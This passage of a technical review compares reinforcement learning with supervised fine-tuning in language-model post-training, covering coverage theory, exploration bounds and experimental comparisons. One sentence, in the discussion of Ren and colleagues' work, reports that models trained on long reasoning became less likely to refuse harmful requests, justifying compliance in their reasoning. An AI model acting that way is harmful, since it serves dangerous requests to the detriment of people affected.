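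Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, hides this ability when worked answers are rare. A worked answer begins with the parity of the first bit alone, and half of the short answers begin with the same token. After that token, the model continues only if worked answers are more common than these short ones, so p must exceed (1 − p)/2, or equivalently 1/3. In the experiments, transformers switched from guessing to perfect accuracy when p was about 1/3.

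### How reward amplifies worked answers

The proof uses a simple RL algorithm called STaR, which runs SFT on the model's own correct answers in repeated rounds. Worked answers are all correct, but only half of the short ones are, so the new share of worked answers is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a worked answer, p/(1 − p), each round. If 1% of answers are worked at the start, the odds are 1 to 99, and after ten rounds they are 1,024 to 99.

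| Rounds | Share of worked answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 100% |

With greedy decoding, the improvement looks sudden. Accuracy seems flat for five rounds and then doubles in the sixth, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

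Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model, a series of linear predictors that each produce one token. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as worked answers become rarer, and the total number of training steps stays polynomial in the number of bits unless worked answers are exponentially rare. The theorem assumes a reward that checks every step of a worked answer, though checking only the final answer usually worked too in the transformer experiments.

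The odds double because guessing succeeds 50% of the time. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a worked answer by the accuracy of worked answers divided by the accuracy of short ones. If short answers were right 90% of the time, the factor would be 1.11, and going from 1% to above 90% would take 65 rounds instead of ten. For the product of two five-digit numbers, where a guess is almost never right, one round would remove practically all the guesses. RL therefore strengthens a method quickly only if that method succeeds much more often than the alternatives.

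None of these rounds teaches the model anything new about parity. A developer who knew that worked answers were better could delete the short ones from the training text, and prediction alone would then succeed quickly. With a reward, the developer doesn't need to know this in advance, even though most of the information in the early scores is only about whether a guess was lucky.

### Coverage

The parity result is a special case of a more general idea. A base model's coverage is the probability that it gives to good answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, express it as the average number of attempts that the model needs to produce a best answer:

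$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{best answers} \mid x)}\right]$$

A low C means good coverage. In Best-of-N, a developer samples N answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chance of missing a best answer is at most C/N. If C is 100, sampling 1,000 answers per prompt finds a best answer at least 90% of the time.

Developers usually judge pretraining by the next-token loss, which can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose each prompt has one good answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1/32 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on nine prompts out of ten, but only one in a billion on the tenth. The good answer has an average surprisal of 5 bits under A and 3 bits under B, so B has the lower loss. B is also far better with a single attempt. But with a thousand attempts per prompt, A will almost certainly solve every prompt, while B will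 still fail on a tenth of them. During RL on that tenth, B would almost never produce a good answer to reinforce.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that captures this difference:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

It is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a lower number is better. At N = 1,000, it is zero for A and 10% for B. At N = 10, it is 100% for A and still 10% for B. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can't distinguish small, widespread errors from large, concentrated ones.

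In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted Best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. A developer can't measure coverage directly on ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints with one another instead, and choosing one for which no other checkpoint assigns N times as much probability to many of the held-out answers.

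### Why prediction produces coverage

The loss can also make a model look worse than it is, because small errors per token add up over a long answer. If these errors total 10 bits per answer, a guarantee based on the loss alone would require roughly 2¹⁰⁰ attempts per prompt to reduce failures to 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can provide good coverage even when such a guarantee is useless.

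The simplest example is an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A training set of 100 examples will probably not contain it, in which case the model that best fits those examples gives the event a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model's coverage is still excellent, because it misses only 0.1% of the data distribution.

The general proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. Each training answer that a model makes N times too rare lowers its fit by log N, compared with the true distribution of the text. A model that does this on many answers fits the training text worse than the true distribution does. If training can choose the true distribution, the best-fitting model therefore can't make many answers this rare. For simple linear models, the share of answers made too rare is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples and barely depends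 on the length of the answers, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length.

This guarantee covers the training text as a whole, so it is much weaker when good answers are rare. If 10% of the answers in the text are good and the model misses a share ε of the text, Best-of-N can fail up to about 10ε of the time. If only one answer in a thousand is good, the bound rises to 1,000ε, which is useful only if ε is well below 0.1%. Mid-training on worked solutions would help by making good answers more common in the text and giving the model more examples to fit.

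### The cost of exploring without coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a cleverer RL algorithm, which searches for good answers instead of waiting for the base model to produce them, can reduce the number of answers that somebody has to score, but not the number that a model has to generate.

The analysis covers models that represent each answer by a list of d features, where training adjusts only the weight of each feature. The training algorithm can sample an answer from the model at any setting of the weights, or look up an answer's reward. It has access to an answer's features only after the model has generated that answer. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the base model. If the base model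 gives the right answer once in a million attempts and the ideal model always gives it, the coefficient is a million.

The proof hides a single good answer that the base model rarely produces. An algorithm can find it by sampling the base model about as many times as the coverage coefficient. Or it can try different weights until some setting makes the hidden answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Any algorithm therefore needs at least roughly a million samples in this example, unless it scores a sizable fraction of all possible answers. (The bound is lower if the KL penalty is strong enough to prevent such a large change in the model.)

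An algorithm can score fewer answers than it generates because, in this setting, the difference in reward between two answers is a fixed linear function of their features. Once it has scores for enough varied answers, it can predict the rest. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many answers with the base model and initially requests scores only for those with unfamiliar features. The number of scores it needs depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, not on coverage. This would be valuable if people had to judge each answer, but it would help much less with unit tests, because generating an attempt usually takes more computation than checking it.

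### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that RL will be efficient, because each update changes the model that generates the next answers. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, can make the best answer exponentially rare before learning to favor it. They construct a case where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer, yet training takes exponentially many steps as the target score approaches the maximum. This happens even when the algorithm uses the exact gradient.

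An invented example with three answers shows how the loss of coverage begins. The best answer has a reward of 1, a decent one has 0.9, and a bad one has 0.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 9.7% |
| Decent | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 16.2% |

The policy gradient adjusts each answer's raw score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. Both good answers' scores rise, but the decent one's rises more because it is seven times as common. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, while the best answer becomes rarer. In the case Huang and colleagues construct, this continues until the best answer almost disappears, and the updates that would raise its score become tiny too.

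A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty strong enough to keep the best answer from almost disappearing also prevents the model from improving much. Huang and colleagues show that a developer can keep the penalty strong but repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Each stage then makes a small, safe improvement, and these accumulate. If every stage is accurate enough, the model remains at least half as likely as the base model to give a best answer on most prompts. The required number of samples and training steps grows in proportion to C instead of exponentially. DeepSeek used a version of this technique when it replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps.

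The theorem is less worrying for RLVR because, with one prompt and a pass/fail reward, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The example requires a decent answer that earns partial reward, which is possible with the graded scores that reward models give in RLHF. Under pass/fail scoring, a model could still lose coverage on some prompts while it improves on others, but the theorem doesn't show how often that happens because it uses a single prompt.

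### Rewards for each step

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a model that must produce one correct sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. If the base model produces that sequence with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, α is 1/kᴺ, so the number of rewards needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The limits on exploration are much weaker when feedback arrives before the end of the answer.

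With ten possible tokens and a 20-token answer, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A learner told only whether a whole guess is right may have to try a large fraction of them, but needs at most ten tries per position, or 200 in all, if told after each token whether the answer is right so far. With this per-token feedback, the base model has to give a reasonable probability to each correct next token, but not to the complete answer.

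Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, more careful pretraining can't avoid the exponential amount of training that RL needs. In their setting, if a base model has seen enough examples to give useful coverage of the hardest prompts, those examples are also enough for it to answer nearly all of them correctly without RL. With too few examples, RL on final results can't make up the difference in a reasonable amount of training. This is a strong form of the view that RL only sharpens what a model learned from prediction, but it depends on unusually strict assumptions. Real mathematics problems, by contrast, have many acceptable solutions, and a lucky guess can pass the check. The alternative of step-by-step rewards is also idealized, because it requires a checker that never misjudges a partial answer.

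### From toy models to real ones

The amplification part of the theory has the best experimental support. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, and a quarter of the examples included worked answers. Greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pretraining and rose rapidly under RL. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked answers, the models did not learn the method during pretraining in any of three runs, and RL failed as well.

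They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which had worked solutions. SFT on this mixture leveled off below the accuracy that SFT reached when every problem had a worked solution. RL quickly closed the gap and then exceeded that accuracy, and by the end the model's solutions no longer resembled the SFT examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that RL first drew on the SFT data and later on the model's pretraining. Their theorem does not cover the later gains, since it deals only with kinds of answers already in the training text.

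The lower bounds are harder to apply to real models because they describe the worst case. In Foster and colleagues' proof, scoring other answers doesn't help the model produce the hidden one. Real tasks overlap, and success on easy problems can make success on harder ones more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer linear transformer that must follow a path through a graph. With rewards only for the final answer, the model learns to move one node at a time, and the method extends to longer paths than those in training. But the training data must include enough short problems, and learning becomes infeasible as they become vanishingly rare. A model therefore doesn't need coverage of every hard problem if it can learn a general method from problems it sometimes solves.

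Most of the proofs also keep the model's features fixed and train only the weights on top of them, whereas RL on a real network can change the features too. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for Best-of-N, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum conditions for RL. Giving real base models hundreds of attempts provides a rough estimate of coverage, although no finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one.

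A model that can perform each step of a solution may still not improve under RL. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on tasks that combine several simple skills. Some checkpoints performed every skill reliably but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills, they occasionally succeeded, and RL then produced large gains. The tasks were synthetic, so they don't show how often large models have this problem, but a developer could test for it before paying for an RL run.

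## Experiments that train the same model both ways

The most direct way to compare prediction with reward is to train one copy of a model each way on the same problems, then test both copies. Researchers have done this many times since 2025, and their main results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in who wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), how many there were, and whether they showed the working or only the answer.

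### Starting reinforcement learning early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model, so they knew what text it had trained on. That text was 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout the run and fine-tuned each one in three ways on the same mathematics problems, using GRPO alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by GRPO. For SFT they used either one worked solution per problem or every solution in the dataset, about 23 per problem. GRPO rewarded correct final answers, with a small extra reward for the right format, and used no worked solutions.

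Every run continued until scores stopped improving, so the experiment compares the best scores each method can reach, regardless of how much computation it needs. On the easier problem set, GRPO would generate about 26 million attempts in ten passes through about 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. SFT with one solution per problem leveled off after five passes, or about 400,000 solutions. GRPO took several days, while SFT took a few hours.

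Bansal and colleagues report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@32 measures how often the model solves a problem at least once in 32 tries.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, on the first try. GRPO raised this to about 18%. Under a widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data, a model of this size would be trained on 20 billion tokens, so RL was already working at a fifth of that amount. If every problem had a 2% pass rate, 48% of groups of 32 attempts would still contain a success. In a separate test, however, groups of 5 and of 64 attempts reached similar final accuracy, and the smaller groups usually needed less compute.

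The 18% figure is favorable because the team ran four random seeds for checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens and reported the best, according to an earlier version of the work, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026). In that range, some GRPO runs improved greatly and others hardly at all, depending only on the seed. Good and bad runs from the same checkpoint had almost identical training reward curves, so the curves couldn't be used to tell them apart. The problem disappeared at about 10 billion tokens. From then on, the methods compared as follows on GSM8K.

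| GRPO alone compared with | Pass@1 | Pass@8 and pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one solution per problem | GRPO better | About equal |
| SFT with one solution, then GRPO | About equal | About equal |
| SFT, about 23 solutions per problem | About equal | SFT better |
| SFT with about 23 solutions, then GRPO | SFT then GRPO better | SFT alone best |

The third row matters as much as the first because the loss function was the same in both, and extra solutions were enough to erase RL's lead. Bansal and colleagues consider one solution per problem the more realistic case because good solutions are expensive to collect. This is true when people write them, but much less so when a stronger model can already solve the problems.

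GRPO alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When GRPO followed SFT, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding others.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO improved every checkpoint but never matched SFT. The team tried two remedies. Pretraining a model four times as large raised scores before and after RL, but the gain from RL was no larger. Adding about 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining worked much better, and GRPO then matched SFT. Over a billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems. GRPO used no worked solutions in fine-tuning, but the model had already trained on similar ones, so the result supports combining prediction and reward more than it supports reward alone.

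### What else changes in the model

Bansal and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on six general benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether with one solution per problem or many. GRPO left it almost unchanged.

This is a practical advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that reward caused it. The learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, a factor of 40, and GRPO also had a small KL penalty. Larger updates would probably do more damage to unrelated abilities under either method. Separating the two explanations would require running SFT at several learning rates and comparing versions that had learned the same amount of mathematics.

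A further experiment combined the methods by averaging a GRPO update and an SFT update at every step, each calculated by its own optimizer. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem and preserved general scores as well as GRPO alone did, but pass@1 was lower than under either method alone. Training with SFT's loss therefore doesn't always erode other abilities, although averaging also shrinks the SFT part of each update.

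### New rules for an old game

The title of Chu, Zhai and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is the most quoted phrase in this debate. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes both text and images, a short round of SFT, then trained it further with either PPO or more SFT, at equal compute.

In the card game, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explains the new rule. In a navigation task, the model trains with compass directions and is tested with "left" and "right". The table gives the percentage correct under the new rules, counted per game for cards and per step for navigation.

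| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse at every version of the new task. In navigation, its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that still answers "north" when only "left" and "right" are accepted will fail almost every step, even with its spatial reasoning intact. A loss of spatial reasoning would not explain such a large drop.

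RL's gains in the card game were modest and depended on retries. After a wrong answer, the checker's comments went back into the prompt and the model could try again. RL raised the score under the new rule by 6 points with ten tries allowed, but by only half a point with one. PPO also needed the SFT that came before it. When applied directly to the base model, it failed in every run because the model rambled and the checker couldn't extract an answer. It also couldn't fix a model that had been through too much SFT, which kept applying the old card values.

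### Changing the examples instead of the method

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told the model to use numbers or letters instead. After SFT on bare answers, accuracy with the new commands was zero. When they kept the new instructions in the prompt but had the grader accept the old commands, accuracy was 93% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training.

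Varying the command names during training solved this, raising Qwen's accuracy on new names from zero to between 84% and 92%. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompt variety also resolves the failures that Chu's team found, but their own results only partly support this. The next table shows accuracy on the test Chu's team used, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
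|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on bare answers, varied rules | 7% | 6% |
| SFT on worked answers | 86% | 86% |
| SFT on worked answers, varied rules | 89% | 89% |
| Brief SFT on worked answers, then RL | 80% | 76% |

Variety alone helped very little here. Most of the improvement came from worked answers, presumably because the new rule requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in the bare answers. An SFT example that shows only a finished formula can't teach the model how to find it. A model trained with RL can write out its reasoning, which gives RL an advantage in such a comparison that is unrelated to reward.

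The worked answers came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn through prediction what another model learned through RL, as R1 did in DeepSeek's second SFT stage. The RL baseline also looks weak in places. In Sokoban, the Llama model scored only 43% after RL on the version it had trained on, compared with 99% after SFT on worked answers. RL clearly outperformed SFT on one test, the five-card game with Llama, by 37% to 23%.

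Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training for longer can change whether SFT appears to generalize. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved but some other scores had fallen, which is the usual evidence that SFT generalizes badly. After eight passes, nearly everything they measured had improved. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 44.1% to 63.3%, and a programming benchmark went from 37.5% to 55.1%.

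Training repeatedly on fewer solutions even worked better than training once on more of them. With the number and size of updates held constant, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. If SFT mainly taught the model to memorize examples, we would expect the opposite.

The content of the examples also mattered less than whether they included long reasoning. Long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu's card game, raised the same model's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%, while mathematics solutions with the long reasoning removed raised it only to 17.0%. The model apparently learned from Countdown to try something, check it and backtrack, and did the same on mathematics problems. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but did not benefit. The models also became less likely to refuse harmful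 requests, as they learned to justify answering in their reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not run RL, so their results weaken the case against SFT but do not show that it matches RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics separately with GRPO and SFT, then tested each version on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Because GRPO had used eight attempts per problem, Hou and colleagues ran SFT again with more answers.

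| SFT examples | Number | General reasoning compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| As many correct answers as GRPO produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers as GRPO produced, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better |

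Hou and colleagues suggest that adding 98,000 wrong answers helped because wrong answers still contain many correct steps. Another possible explanation is that some of the tests partly measure whether the model answers in the expected form. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tasks, usually offers ten choices, so guessing should score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and a model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1%. A score as far below chance as 1.1% almost certainly means that the grader often found no answer to mark. GRPO improved the average score by 10 points, and about 3 of those came from MMLU-Pro alone. Some of what both sides call generalization is probably the ability to finish an answer properly on an unfamiliar kind of question.

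The best mixture in the last row is again mostly text from a model already trained with RL, so anyone using this recipe in place of RL would first have to train a model with RL.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

A cleaner comparison runs SFT on the model's own correct answers instead of a stronger author's. As discussed earlier, this is claimed to do worse than RL, but there is reason to doubt that applying a loss to every token is the cause. On average, the first SFT update points in the same direction as a policy gradient update, although the two differ in size.

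Let P be the model's pass rate on one problem. If SFT uses one correct answer that the current model has just written, its average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P}$$

The plain policy gradient for the same problem is ∇P, and GRPO's is approximately ∇P divided by √(P(1 − P)), the standard deviation of the reward. The three gradients weight easy and hard problems differently.

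| Pass rate | Policy gradient | SFT on one correct answer | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

So SFT on fresh correct answers is a form of policy gradient that weights hard problems heavily, provided the model solves them at least once. Any remaining gap between SFT and RL must come from discarding the wrong answers or from training on answers sampled from an earlier version of the model.

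In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models benefit from learning from their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. RAFT, a simple method in which the model generates new answers throughout training and learns only from the correct ones, was competitive with PPO and GRPO. An improved version learned faster than GRPO at first but fell behind later. They attribute the later slowdown to the model's answers becoming less varied when training doesn't make wrong answers less likely. They also found that much of GRPO's advantage over the basic policy gradient method came from ignoring problems on which every attempt failed.

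The claim that self-training does worse is therefore right about a single round of SFT on a fixed set of answers, but mostly wrong about self-training with fresh answers. RAFT also has a loss on every token, so its results suggest that such a loss probably isn't the problem. The parity proof in the previous section supports this, since repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers was enough to make a rare method dominant.

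### One training problem

RL can also work with very little data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. Test accuracy kept improving even after the model was solving the training problem almost every time.

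The researchers estimate that 29 points of that 37.6-point gain came from correcting the format of the answers. The other 8.6 points are still surprising, but the model can't have learned algebra from one numerical answer. It produced many different solutions to the problem, and the reward favored certain habits among them. SFT on one fixed solution offers no such variety. The experiment is good evidence that RL needs few problems when the base model is already capable, but we can learn little from it about how RL would do on a subject that the base model hardly knows.

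### A teacher's score on every token

On-policy distillation makes it possible to change how dense the feedback is while the model continues to write its own text. The procedure resembles RL up to the point of scoring:

1. The model in training, the student, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A stronger teacher model calculates the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. The teacher doesn't write anything, so this takes only one pass through the text.
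3. Each token receives its own advantage, log p_teacher − log p_student.
4. A policy gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Averaged over the student's answers, the advantage is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so training moves the student closer to the teacher on the text that the student produces. Suppose the student gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.05. The advantages are +0.18 and −2.30. If the second token begins a mistaken step, the penalty falls mainly on that token.

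In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab compared distillation directly with RL. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer updates. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall, because it also works with shorter answers and smaller batches. Both models learned from text they generated themselves and reached about the same level, so the saving comes from the teacher's feedback on every token.

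The company's comparison with SFT, described earlier, instead varied which model wrote the answers. The teacher wrote them in SFT and the student wrote them in distillation, while both methods gave feedback on every token. Distillation needed far fewer additional prompts. Together, the two comparisons suggest that training on the model's own text and giving dense feedback each help a great deal when the other is already in place.

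The saving over RL doesn't include the cost of producing the teacher, which in this case was an RL run.

### Rewards for predicting text

Two other methods use rewards to train models to predict ordinary text, so they need neither a teacher nor problems with checkable answers. Bansal and colleagues say that both insert a sampled chain of reasoning before each prediction.

In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short thought c before predicting the next token x_t of an existing document. The reward is the gain in log-likelihood that the thought brings:

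$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, c) - \log p_{\text{slow}}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. In the four-word example, the model gave "vase" a probability of 0.05. If a thought about the flowers raises this to 0.20, the reward is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If a thought lowers it to 0.025, the reward is −0.69 nats. A policy gradient then makes helpful thoughts more common.

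Any position in any document can supply a reward, so rewards are more frequent than with a check at the end of a long answer. The reward is also graded, so a thought the model writes can receive some reward even when the correct token, which comes from the document, remains unlikely. This avoids the problem of a model learning nothing from problems it never solves.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%, and the benefit persisted after both versions went through the same fine-tuning. On a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, it raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. Writing thoughts takes much more compute per token of text than ordinary prediction, so RLP should be compared with additional pretraining that uses equal compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP did better in that comparison too. Both models had already been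 through extensive pretraining, so these results show that RLP is useful late in training, but not that it can replace pretraining on the first trillions of tokens.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder reward. The model reasons, then predicts how the text continues, and earns 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics text predicted tokens about as accurately as a related 32-billion-parameter model. Despite the name, training started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The all-or-nothing reward probably made that necessary, since a model that hadn't learned to use its reasoning would gain little from it.

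### When the author matters and when the density does

These experiments rely heavily on a few models, especially the Qwen family, whose pretraining text Alibaba hasn't published. If that text included some of the test problems or close copies of them, a little training with either method could make the model recall memorized solutions, which would look like fast learning. Results also vary between model families. Ren's solutions raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score by 51 points but InternLM2.5-20B's by only 15. Bansal's team knew what data their model was trained on, but the model has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use.

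Unequal tuning is an equally serious problem. Whether SFT makes one pass over the data or eight can decide which method wins, and researchers naturally work harder on the method they are proposing. Bansal and colleagues cite a finding that several published methods that mix SFT and RL had beaten only badly implemented SFT, and that ordinary SFT followed by RL could match or exceed them.

Even so, some conclusions seem fairly safe. When there are plenty of good worked answers, it matters less who wrote them than the early papers suggested. SFT can match RL if it trains on many solutions per problem for enough passes, and dense feedback lets it do so with much less compute. When there are only a few answers, or answers without worked steps, it helps a great deal to have the model write its own, because it can then practice more than one way of reaching the result. Training on the model's own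 answers also seems to help preserve its other abilities, though this is less certain because the learning rates differed.

Dense feedback matters most when the model is already training on text it wrote itself and a competent teacher can grade that text. Without such a teacher or answers to imitate, a developer has to rely on sparse rewards. Many of the best SFT results above depend on earlier training with sparse rewards, because the worked answers came from models that had been through RL.

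## Human feedback: main signal or refinement

Most of the experiments above rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas RLHF uses a reward that reflects human preferences. Researchers also disagree about how much RLHF contributes to an assistant. Some think it mostly brings out a helpful style that the base model could already produce, while others think it is what makes a base model usable. The mathematics seems to support the first view, because the best model under RLHF's usual objective is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted.

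### The best model under a KL penalty

The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, with p for the model in training and p₀ for the starting model, it is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

To find the distribution that maximizes J, multiply each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

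$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in J, the p₀ terms cancel and leave

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes. DPO's loss is also derived from this result.

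Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the rarer answer scores 2 points higher. With β at 0.5, the rarer answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(2/0.5), or 54.6. The weights are then 0.9 and 5.46, so the rarer answer's new probability is 5.46/6.36, or 0.86. The new model is 1.6 nats from the old one. Other values of β give very different results for the same answers and rewards.

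| β | New probability of the rarer answer | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | 2.3 |

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and p\* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the rarer answer are 1 to 9, the evidence favors it by a factor of 54.6, and the posterior odds are about 6 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β in the same terms. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain.

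Some updates of this kind are clearly refinements. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, the posterior removes every answer that contains a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Without a penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code where RL without a penalty produced repetitive or less fluent output.

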